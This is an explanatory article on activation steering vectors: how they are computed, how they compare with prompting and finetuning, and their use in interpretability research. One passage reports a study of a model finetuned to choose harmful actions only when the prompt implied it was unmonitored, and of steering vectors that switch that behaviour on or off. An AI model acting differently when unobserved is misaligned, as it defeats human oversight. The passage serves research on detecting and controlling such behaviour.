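# Activation steering vectors: how they work, how they compare with in-context learning, and their use in alignment and interpretability research

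## What a steering vector is and where it acts in a language model

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations while the model runs, in order to change the text it produces. This leaves the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged, so the model behaves as before when researchers stop adding the vector. Researchers use the technique partly to control what a model writes and partly to study how it represents concepts such as sentiment or truth.

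### Inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The transformer then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each of its activations contains 12,288 numbers (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*).

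Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Steering is natural to try because the layers already pass information to one another by adding vectors to the stream. An experimenter can add one too, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

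In each layer, attention heads, small units that work in parallel, move information from one token's residual stream to another's, and then a feedforward network works on each token separately. A token can receive information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores into next-token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. It then adds one token to the end of the text and runs again to produce the next.

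Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is useful for comparing them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

### The intervention

In its simplest form, steering is a single addition:

**h′ = h + αv**

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the steering vector, which has as many entries as *h*, and *α* is a number that sets the steering strength. The model uses *h′* in place of *h* for the rest of its computation. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, call this constant steering, because the same *αv* is added at every steered token, whatever the text is about. They note that most of the well-known methods use it. Applying the formula requires choosing a layer, a set of token positions and a strength.

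The choice of layer determines how much of the network a steering vector can affect. In a single forward pass, a vector added at layer 20 affects all the later layers but none of the earlier ones. Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Some steer only one, often the last token of the prompt, and others steer many. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, adds its vectors at every token after the user's prompt. Even a vector added at one token can affect all the tokens that follow, because attention heads can carry its effects forward.

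The strength *α* scales the steering vector *v*, and a negative *α* reverses its direction. Steering adds *αv* to the model's activations, so the size of the change depends on both *α* and the length of *v*. A strength of 5 with a vector of length 1 makes a smaller change than a strength of 1 with a vector of length 10. Some researchers therefore rescale *v* to length 1. The change must be large enough to noticeably affect the behaviour without harming the model's performance. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), people still find a workable value of *α* largely by ad hoc tuning.

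In one experiment, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed a steering vector *v* by taking the average activation on one group of test items, subtracting the average on the rest, and scaling the result to length 1. It then added *v*, multiplied by a strength *α*, to the activations at layer 40, at every token position, while the model wrote its answers. Layer 40 was in the middle of the range of layers where a classifier reading the activations worked best, and it left half the network to act on the change. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between outputs came from *α* and not from random sampling. A run with *α* = 0 served as the control.

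A made-up model with two-entry activations and a two-word vocabulary illustrates the arithmetic. The entries of its activation are the scores for "good" and "bad", in that order. If the activation is (1, 2), the probability of "good" is *e*¹ / (*e*¹ + *e*²), or 0.27. The steering vector (1, −1) raises the first score and lowers the second. Adding it once gives (2, 1) and raises the probability of "good" to 0.73. Adding it twice gives (3, 0) and a probability of 0.95.

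| Strength α | Steered activation | Probability of "good" | Cosine similarity to (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 3) | 0.05 | −0.71 |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | (3, 0) | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Each addition changes the gap between the two scores by exactly 2, but the first raises the probability by 46 percentage points and the second by only 22, because a probability cannot exceed 1. The effect is less regular in a real model. Dozens of layers may lie between the addition and the scores, and their outputs do not change in proportion to their inputs. The activation also carries other information, such as grammar and subject matter, which the addition may disturb.

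### In-context learning and other ways to change a model's output

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is to change its prompt. In-context learning is when a model adapts to a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, given the prompt "sea → mer, dog → chien, cheese →", a capable model will give a high probability to "fromage", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. Each worked example is called a shot, so this is a two-shot prompt. Prompts with a handful of examples or more are called few-shot prompts.

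Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its context window. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the model scored 81.5 out of 100 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. They left open whether "learning" here means that the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

A steering vector is added directly to the residual stream. A prompt also changes activations, but through the model's own computation, as attention heads carry information from the prompt's tokens to later ones. Finetuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, changes the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a run of the model to a path across a landscape, in which finetuning reshapes the ground, prompting moves the starting point,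 and steering pushes the path off course partway along. Steering and prompting are easy to undo, while finetuning generally is not.

Activation steering is closely related to finetuning. Many of the computations in a network have the form *Wx + b*, where *W* is a matrix of weights, *x* is the input, and *b* is a bias, a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the input. Finetuning can change both *W* and *b*, while *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes activation steering as changing *b* alone. If an engineer permanently added *αv* as an extra bias at the chosen layer, the modified model would behave just like the original with constant steering at every token. A constant vector shifts every activation at that layer by the same amount, so any difference in its effect between inputs has to come from what the activations already contained and from how later layers respond.

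Like finetuning, weight editing changes a model's weights, but it is more targeted and usually aims to alter a particular fact. For example, GPT models complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". The method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) changes such an association by altering the weights of one feedforward layer. The edit stays in the model for every later prompt until someone reverses it.

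Activation patching is the technique most similar to steering, but it replaces an activation instead of adding to it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the standard procedure: run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations, run it again on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite some of the second run's activations with the saved ones, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". If it moves, the patched activations carry information about which landmark the prompt names. In the two-number model, patching would replace (1, 2) with, say, (3, 0). Steering by (1, −1) at strength 2 gives the same result here, but it would give a different result from another starting activation because it adds to the existing values. Patching also has no strength setting like *α*, and researchers mostly use it to locate information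 in a network.

### From word vectors to language models

The idea of changing meaning by adding vectors is older than the transformer. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks that gave each word a vector. They reported that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the one for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen". In a companion paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Madrid minus Spain plus France gives a vector closest to Paris. These famous examples make the method look somewhat more reliable than it was. On a test with thousands of such analogies, one of the better models in the first paper answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar correctly. Only exact matches counted,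 and the search excluded the words in the question.

Image researchers adopted the same arithmetic. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, used a network that compressed photographs of faces into vectors and rebuilt faces from them. They averaged the vectors of faces with some attribute, such as glasses, and subtracted the average vector of faces without it. Adding the difference to another face's vector put glasses on that face. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, made a "smile vector" the same way, which could be added to give a face a smile or subtracted to remove one.

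White also found a problem that still affects the technique. Removing a smile made faces look more male. In the photographs used to compute the vector, about 53% of the women were smiling but only about 40% of the men, so the difference between the averages partly reflected gender as well as smiling. White eliminated the effect by duplicating photographs until the two attributes were balanced.

One forerunner in text generation, according to Ostermann and colleagues, was the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a language model that researchers could hold at a fixed value to make the output positive or negative. The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They first asked whether a single vector could make a model produce a particular sentence word for word. They froze the smallest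 version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and used gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that improve a stated objective) to find the vector that made each target sentence most probable. The vectors worked best in the middle of the network. When they were inserted at layer 6 or 7, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target text. The BLEU score was 34 when they were inserted at the input embedding, before the first layer, and under 7 when they were inserted just before the model computes its output scores.

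The same researchers then used a method much closer to present practice. They averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the difference to the vectors of other reviews. "The desserts were very bland" did not change at multiples of 0.5 and 1.0, but became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5. Steering from positive to negative worked less well. A compliment about the taste of some food became the word "bitter" repeated over and over at 1.5, and became a proper complaint only at 2.0.

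These vectors still needed a separate search for every sentence. In 2023 several groups showed that a vector could be found with far less computation and would work across many prompts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to its activations while it continued the prompt "I hate you because". The unsteered continuation was an insult, and the steered one was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Li and colleagues independently developed a related method for making models answer more truthfully, and Zou and colleagues soon followed with a broader set of techniques called "representation engineering".

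### Why researchers are interested

Steering vectors are attractive as a way to control a model because they are small, take effect at once, can be turned up or down and take up no room in the prompt. Turner and colleagues also hoped they might bring out behaviour that no prompt can. They imagined a model that can imitate both eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians but has seen no eloquent mathematics in training. The model would assign low probability to eloquent mathematical prose whatever the prompt, but adding vectors might activate both abilities at once. This was a conjecture, and Heyman and Vandeputte have since observed that steering methods often do worse than simply asking for the behaviour in a prompt.

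Steering is useful to researchers even when other methods control a model's output better, because it tests cause and effect. A classifier may be able to tell from a model's activations whether a review is positive, but this shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it. Adding a vector to the activations tests whether the change affects the output. If one fixed direction reliably makes text more positive across many prompts, this is some evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The evidence is weaker than it may appear, because a vector can make text more cheerful without being the direction the model itself uses to represent cheerfulness.

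## How steering vectors are computed

The formula *h* + *αv* works with any vector *v* that has as many entries as *h*, so the difficult part of steering is finding one with the intended effect. Researchers can calculate a vector from recorded activations, search for one by gradient descent, or use a direction already in the network. These methods require different data and very different amounts of computation.

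### Subtracting one prompt from another

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two short prompts. One expresses the property a researcher wants and the other expresses its opposite. If *h*₊ and *h*₋ are the model's activations on these prompts at a chosen layer, the steering vector is

**v = h₊ − h₋**

Computing and using the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes five steps:

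1. If the two prompts split into different numbers of tokens, pad the shorter one on the right until they match.
2. Run the model on "Love" and save the activation that enters the chosen layer at each token. Each activation is a list of 1,600 numbers.
3. Do the same for "Hate", and subtract its activations from those for "Love", token by token.
4. Multiply the differences by the steering strength, which is typically below 15.
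5. Run the model on "I hate you because", add the scaled differences to the activations entering the same layer, and let the run continue.

Step 3 produces one difference for each token of the padded prompts, so the method changes the activations at only a few positions in the user's prompt. The calculation takes two short forward passes and no training.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on topics as well as sentiment. Subtracting the activations on a blank space from those on "weddings" gave a vector that made GPT-2-XL better at predicting sentences about weddings and left it about as good on other sentences. The tokens whose probability rose most were mostly wedding words. Vectors for other single-word topics also worked, except the one for "art".

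With only one pair, the subtraction keeps every difference between the two prompts, including unwanted ones. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases they usually appear in, and all of these differences end up in the vector.

### Averaging over many pairs

Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues developed, deals with this by averaging over many contrast pairs. Each pair consists of one question with two different answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. For *N* pairs, with *xᵢ*⁺ and *xᵢ*⁻ as the two texts in pair *i*,

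**v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]**

This is called a difference-of-means vector because averaging the differences gives the same result as subtracting one average from the other. Suppose each difference is the behaviour's direction plus random variation from the wording of that pair. If the variation is independent between pairs, its typical size in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so it is a tenth as large with 100 pairs as with one. Averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share. If the answers showing the behaviour are always longer, the vector will partly encode length, just as White's smile vector partly encoded gender.

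Rimsky and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 Chat, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, by steering behaviours such as making up facts. They measured the effects with multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing. The vectors changed the models' behaviour significantly, added to the effects of finetuning or a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), and only slightly reduced the models' abilities. The models are now old, but researchers still use the method as a baseline for newer ones.

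### Which activations to use

An averaged vector also depends on which text and which tokens researchers record activations from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the source of the activations and keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They used three open models and 20 targets: 11 topics for the model to mention, such as cats or coffee, seven styles, refusal, and nonsensical answers. For each source, they built vectors in four or five standard ways, searched over layers and strengths, and kept the best result. A steered answer counted as a success only if another model judged that it showed the target behaviour and was still readable.

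For the emoji style, the "prompt only" source was an instruction to use many emojis, followed by a question. The "prompt and answer" source added a reply full of emojis, and the "answer only" source was that reply alone. The researchers used either the activations at the last token or the average over all the tokens.

| Source text | Tokens read | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average success |
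|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 0.336 | 0.506 | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| Prompt only | All | 0.164 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | Last | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.473 | 0.248 |
| Prompt and answer | All | 0.231 | 0.527 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last | 0.078 | 0.241 | 0.330 | 0.216 |
| Answer only | All | 0.119 | 0.193 | 0.281 | 0.198 |

Text that visibly shows the behaviour was the worst source of vectors on average, and the best was the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour but does not yet contain it. Ye and colleagues argue that at this token the model is about to produce the behaviour, whereas later activations partly record what the text already contains. On Qwen, averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better than using the last prompt token. That may still fit the explanation, because at many points in a reply full of emojis the model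 is about to write another one. When vectors from answers worked, they did point partly in the same direction as vectors taken just before the behaviour.

A second experiment tested this more directly, with prompts that stop just before the target. For the topic of dogs, one prompt gave an instruction to write about dogs and three complete exchanges that mentioned them, then broke off partway through an answer, after the words "I feel less stressed with my". Vectors from the last token of such prompts worked best on all three models. (Researchers take task vectors from a similar place, the end of a prompt full of worked examples.)

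An activation from that token also contains information about the chat format, the question and how the sentence might generally continue. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the model on the unfinished exchange without the instruction and examples, and subtracted the resulting activation. This "tail subtraction" gave better vectors than ordinary contrast pairs did.

Each of these success rates is the best found for that source in a search over layers and strengths, so a researcher who picks one layer and strength in advance should expect lower rates. An earlier study reached a different conclusion about source texts, but only for a few personality traits.

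### Training a vector

Researchers can also train a vector by gradient descent instead of calculating it from recorded activations. Subramani and colleagues did this for single sentences. To train a vector, researchers must state precisely what it should achieve.

Bi-directional preference optimization, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a set of prompts, each with a response *r*⁺ that shows the behaviour and a response *r*⁻ that does not. Let P(*r* | *v*) be the probability the model gives to a response when *v* is added to its activations, and P(*r* | 0) the probability without steering. The quantity

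**G(v) = log [P(r⁺ | v) / P(r⁺ | 0)] − log [P(r⁻ | v) / P(r⁻ | 0)]**

measures how far the vector shifts the model towards *r*⁺ and away from *r*⁻. Training then minimises

**loss = −average of log σ(d · β · G(d · v))**

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that sets how sharply the loss responds. The number *d* is +1 or −1 with equal chance. When it is +1, the procedure adds the vector, and the loss falls if the model shifts towards *r*⁺. When it is −1, the procedure subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the model shifts towards *r*⁻. The method is called bi-directional because it trains one vector to work both ways.

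For example, take β = 1 and *d* = +1. A vector of zeros changes nothing, so *G* is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If a trained vector doubles the probability of *r*⁺ and halves that of *r*⁻, *G* becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

Training a vector takes more compute than averaging activations, because each step runs the model forwards and then backwards to adjust the vector, but it can need much less data. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained on one prompt to raise the probability of a chosen continuation, to lower it, or to raise the probability of one continuation while lowering that of another.

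One test used a model that other researchers had finetuned to choose harmful actions in role-play scenarios, but only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Each vector came from a single prompt on which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched 93.4% of the model's harmless choices to harmful ones, and subtracting it switched 83.4% of the harmful choices to harmless ones. The creators of the test had earlier tried contrastive activation addition, also using only prompts with good behaviour. Their vector caused harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it. The 93.4% somewhat overstates the new method's typical performance, because it comes from the best vector and results varied widely with the training prompt.

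Trained vectors can also produce broad changes. *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes training a separate vector for each layer of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model trained only to continue text. With the vectors added, the model behaved like a chat assistant, ended its turns properly, and consistently referred to itself as an AI.

### Whether averaging or training gives better vectors

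In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) argues that trained vectors change the target behaviour more effectively, better preserve the quality of the text and have fewer unintended effects on other behaviours. Hewitt cites Cao and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, and a companion note, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*. The note's title points to a distinction between the form of an intervention, such as adding a vector, and the procedure that estimates the vector's numbers. A steering experiment may fail because its vector was poorly estimated, and a better vector of the same form might have succeeded.

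One argument for averaging is that it takes less compute than gradient descent. Another is that an averaged vector comes from states the model actually enters when it reads or writes certain texts, while gradient descent can exploit any direction that raises the probability of the target text, even one the model doesn't normally use. Hewitt mentions a 2026 essay by Africa that defends difference-of-means vectors partly on these grounds. Hewitt sees something in the intuition, but replies that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that anyone who thinks they are more natural should define "natural" and show that the definition favours them.

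Hewitt is probably right about control. A procedure that directly optimises the output has an obvious advantage over one that never measures it, and the single-example experiments support him. In one, researchers steered a small Gemma model that had started to give a false answer, and some trained vectors led to less abnormal text than contrastive activation addition did. But the size of the advantage is uncertain. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, changing only the source of the activations more than doubled the average success rate, so a comparison that takes its averaged vectors from a poor source will understate how well averaging can work. Beating an averaged vector is also a limited achievement, since a Google DeepMind team found that trained vectors did not beat prompting on Gemini 1.5.

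The flexibility of training is a drawback when the goal is to study what a model represents. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and it would be hard to say which concept that vector represents.

### Directions already in the network

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to get steering vectors without specifying a behaviour in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active parts, or features. It approximates each activation as

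**h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …**

where *b* is a fixed vector, each *dᵢ* is a fixed direction, and most of the numbers *fᵢ* are zero for any given token. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active, guess what it represents, and use its direction *dᵢ* as a steering vector. Training the autoencoder is expensive but requires no labelled examples, and it then supplies many candidate vectors at no further cost.

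An autoencoder may not learn the feature a researcher wants. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features, and one set of autoencoders for a chat model failed to find the model's direction for refusing requests. A feature can also be active without affecting the output. According to a post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for interpretability research, two features may both be active on a prompt yet connect to entirely different features in later layers, so that only one influences what the model writes. Giving a language model information about these connections modestly improved its ability to predict which features would work for steering.

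In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, showed that researchers may not need to train anything. A feedforward layer contains thousands of neurons, and each one has a fixed output vector. When the layer processes a token, it multiplies each neuron's output vector *wⱼ* by that neuron's current activation *aⱼ* and adds the results to the residual stream:

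**output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …**

Each term has the same form as *αv*. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines how strongly the model adds the vector. To steer with a neuron, a researcher takes its output vector and chooses the strength by hand. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output, and found that the neurons' vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did.

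This is surprising because many researchers had given up on single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), argues that a neuron's output can be clear even when its inputs look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a question about a password-cracking program and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the right answer to the Gospel question and the start of the program's name, John the Ripper. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

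Another approach is to find the directions in which a small push at an earlier layer has the largest effect at a later one. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compute these directions from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number at the later layer changes when each number at the earlier layer changes slightly. This requires roughly 15 forward passes and no contrast pairs, but a direction with a large effect may not be useful, so someone still has to check what each direction does to the text.

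### Choosing the layer, tokens and strength

Whichever method they use to compute a vector, researchers usually test it on a set of prompts at a range of layers and strengths, score the outputs, and keep the best combination. Turner and colleagues tried their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL. It had some effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. It became less effective at later layers. GPT-2-XL has 48 layers, so layer 6 is rather early for a method that generally works best in the middle of a network, and the best layer for one vector may be a poor choice for another.

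A steering vector can be computed from activations at one layer and added at another, and Ye and colleagues searched over both layers. Unlike activation addition, their procedure added vectors only while the model was generating its answer.

The scoring must cover text quality as well as behaviour, or the search will favour steering strengths that ruin the output. When Turner and colleagues steered OPT, a model from Meta, to be less toxic, its toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Steering Llama 3 reduced fluency less, but toxicity also fell less, from 0.114 to 0.108.

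Searching for the best layer and strength can easily take more computation than computing the vector. Trying ten layers and five strengths on 100 prompts means generating 5,000 answers, whereas averaging a vector from 100 contrast pairs takes 200 forward passes. After the search, steering adds very little computation. *On representation steering* estimates the increase at about 0.0002% for a typical model with 7 billion parameters.

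### Strength that varies with the input

Constant steering applies the same push whether or not the model is already behaving well. Several newer methods adjust the strength to the situation, and a dispute in November 2026 produced a clear example. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's score on the MATH-500 problem set rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues called this "natively" editing the weights and presented it as a new way to program neural networks.

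Qwen's main problem was getting stuck repeating the same few lines. It hit its limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, examined the logs to see how Astra fixed this. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that looped. Astra then computed a difference-of-means vector, *v*, from Qwen's activations on these texts. The vector has length 1 and points towards looping.

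Astra then edited neurons' output vectors in two layers. The amount by which a neuron with output vector *wⱼ* pushes the model towards looping is the dot product *v* · *wⱼ* (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). Astra subtracted a multiple *k* of this amount:

**wⱼ → wⱼ − k(v · wⱼ)v**

At *k* = 1 the neuron no longer pushes towards looping at all. At *k* = 6 the push reverses and becomes five times as strong, so a push of +2 becomes −10. Since every edited neuron changes only along *v*, the new output of the whole layer is

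**new output = old output + (g · a)v**

where *a* is the list of the neurons' activations and *g* has the entry −*k*(*v* · *wⱼ*) for each edited neuron and zero for the others. This is the steering formula with *g* · *a* in place of the constant *α*. If Astra had edited every neuron in a layer, the strength would be −*k* times the layer's own push towards looping, and the edit would have no effect on a token where the layer was not pushing that way.

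Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, that the edit is a special case of steering whose strength depends on the context. The dispute was also about how Astra found the edit. Honnibal (2026) pointed out in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra had written Python programs to work out the fix, rather than just looking at Qwen's raw weights as it had in some of the other experiments.

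Barry reports that Qwen's accuracy on practice problems was about 9% before the edit. It rose to 33% when Astra edited every neuron in the two layers at *k* = 1, and to 48% at *k* = 3. The same kind of edit along a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the direction mattered. Editing only 64 neurons in each layer at *k* = 6 gave the highest accuracy, 55%.

Finding the direction took Astra 15 minutes, and choosing the neurons and the strength took about eight hours. Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of inequalities. The program found values of *g* that counteract looping strongly on tokens inside a loop and very little on productive tokens. Barry's edit changed about an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same test. Wang and colleagues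 also improved on Astra's edit by training the part that determines the strength while keeping the direction fixed.

They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers. The difference was small in Barry's tests, where a direction from Qwen's own answers scored 47.8% on MATH-500 and did slightly better than Astra's direction on an instruction-following test. The advantage of invented texts may therefore depend on how the steering strength is set.

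The edit works by keeping the model from getting stuck in loops, so it helps only models that have this problem. When Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, Astra could not meaningfully improve the model's mathematics.

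## Replacing the examples in a prompt with a vector

Most steering vectors push a model towards a topic, a style or a habit. In 2023 two research groups reported that a vector can also make a model do a specific task, such as naming a country's capital, without the worked examples it would normally need. According to both groups, the model condenses the examples in its prompt into a single vector, which researchers can then insert when the model runs on a prompt without examples. This would partly explain how in-context learning works. It would also save computation, because the model would not have to process the same examples with every new question.

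To put the claim more exactly, let *S* be the examples, *x* a new input, and *T*(*S*, *x*) the model's output when the prompt contains both. Then

**T(S, x) ≈ f(x, θ), where θ = A(S)**

Here *A* stands for the early layers, which turn the examples *S* into a vector *θ* without using *x*. The later layers, *f*, apply *θ* to *x* without using the examples again. Neither claim is obvious, because attention heads at every layer have access to both *S* and *x*. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines success as accuracy with the vector that is close to accuracy with the examples and higher than accuracy with neither.

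### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested the claim by running the two halves separately. For naming capitals, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on several examples followed by a dummy query, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →".
2. Save the activation at the last arrow after layer *L*. This is the task vector *θ*.
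3. Run the model on "Kenya →" with no examples. At layer *L*, replace the arrow's activation with *θ*, and let the remaining layers finish the run.
4. Repeat with different values of *L* on a set of development questions, and keep the layer that gives the highest accuracy.

The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector. If the first prompt had ended with "Kenya →", the saved activation might already have contained "Nairobi". Because the dummy query uses "Peru" instead, the model can only produce "Nairobi" by combining the task information in *θ* with the word "Kenya", which the later layers can still read from the "Kenya" token. Step 3 is a form of activation patching, so there is no steering strength to set.

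Hendel and colleagues tested 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The vectors kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that examples gave, while models given neither reached only 10–20%. LLaMA 13B named the right capital 17% of the time with no help, 84% with the vector and 86% with examples. The vector worked less well for translating French words into English, where accuracy was 25% with no help, 54% with the vector and 72% with examples.

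In another experiment, the prompt contained examples of one task, while the vector put into the activations came from a different task. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense and the vector came from prompts about the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The later layers evidently relied mostly on the vector, even though the examples were still available.

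The name "task vector" has an older meaning. Ilharco and colleagues coined it for a model's weights after finetuning on a task minus its weights before. That kind of task vector has an entry for every weight, so about 6 billion for GPT-J, an open model from 2021, while one of GPT-J's activations has only 4,096 entries. Hendel and colleagues reused the name because they saw a similar motivation behind the two ideas.

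### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found a similar effect with a vector that they add to the residual stream. They began with the average activation at the last token of many prompts containing examples of antonyms. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model give the antonym of a new word 24.3% of the time. An average activation also contains whatever else the prompts have in common, such as their format, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task itself. For naming capitals, the method works as follows:

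1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers, as in "France → Cairo, Japan → Paris, Egypt → Tokyo, Peru →", so that the examples no longer show a consistent task. The model now gives "Lima" a lower probability.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

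**effect = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)**

4. Do this for every head, average the effects over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up the chosen heads' average outputs on prompts about capitals. The sum is the function vector:

**v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀**

6. Add *v* at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way through the network.

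For instance, if "Lima" has a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled examples and 0.25 when a head's output is replaced with its average, that head's effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues kept 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads. They used the same 10 heads for every task, but the function vectors differ between tasks because the heads' average outputs differ.

Over six tasks, the function vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, while the simpler averaged activations raised it only to 9.5%. With function vectors, the accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages count only questions that the model answers correctly with ten examples in its prompt. When naming countries' capitals, GPT-J with the vector got 83.2% of those questions right, and its accuracy over all countries would be lower.

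The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J normally continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam."

Raising the probability of likely answers may account for a good part of the capitals vector's effect, but very little of the antonym vector's. When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector directly into token scores, the top tokens included capitals such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built substitute vectors that matched only the 100 highest-scoring tokens. The substitute for capitals still scored 58.1%, but the one for antonyms scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the real antonym vector. Function vectors also had little effect in late layers, which suggests that later computation has to act on them.

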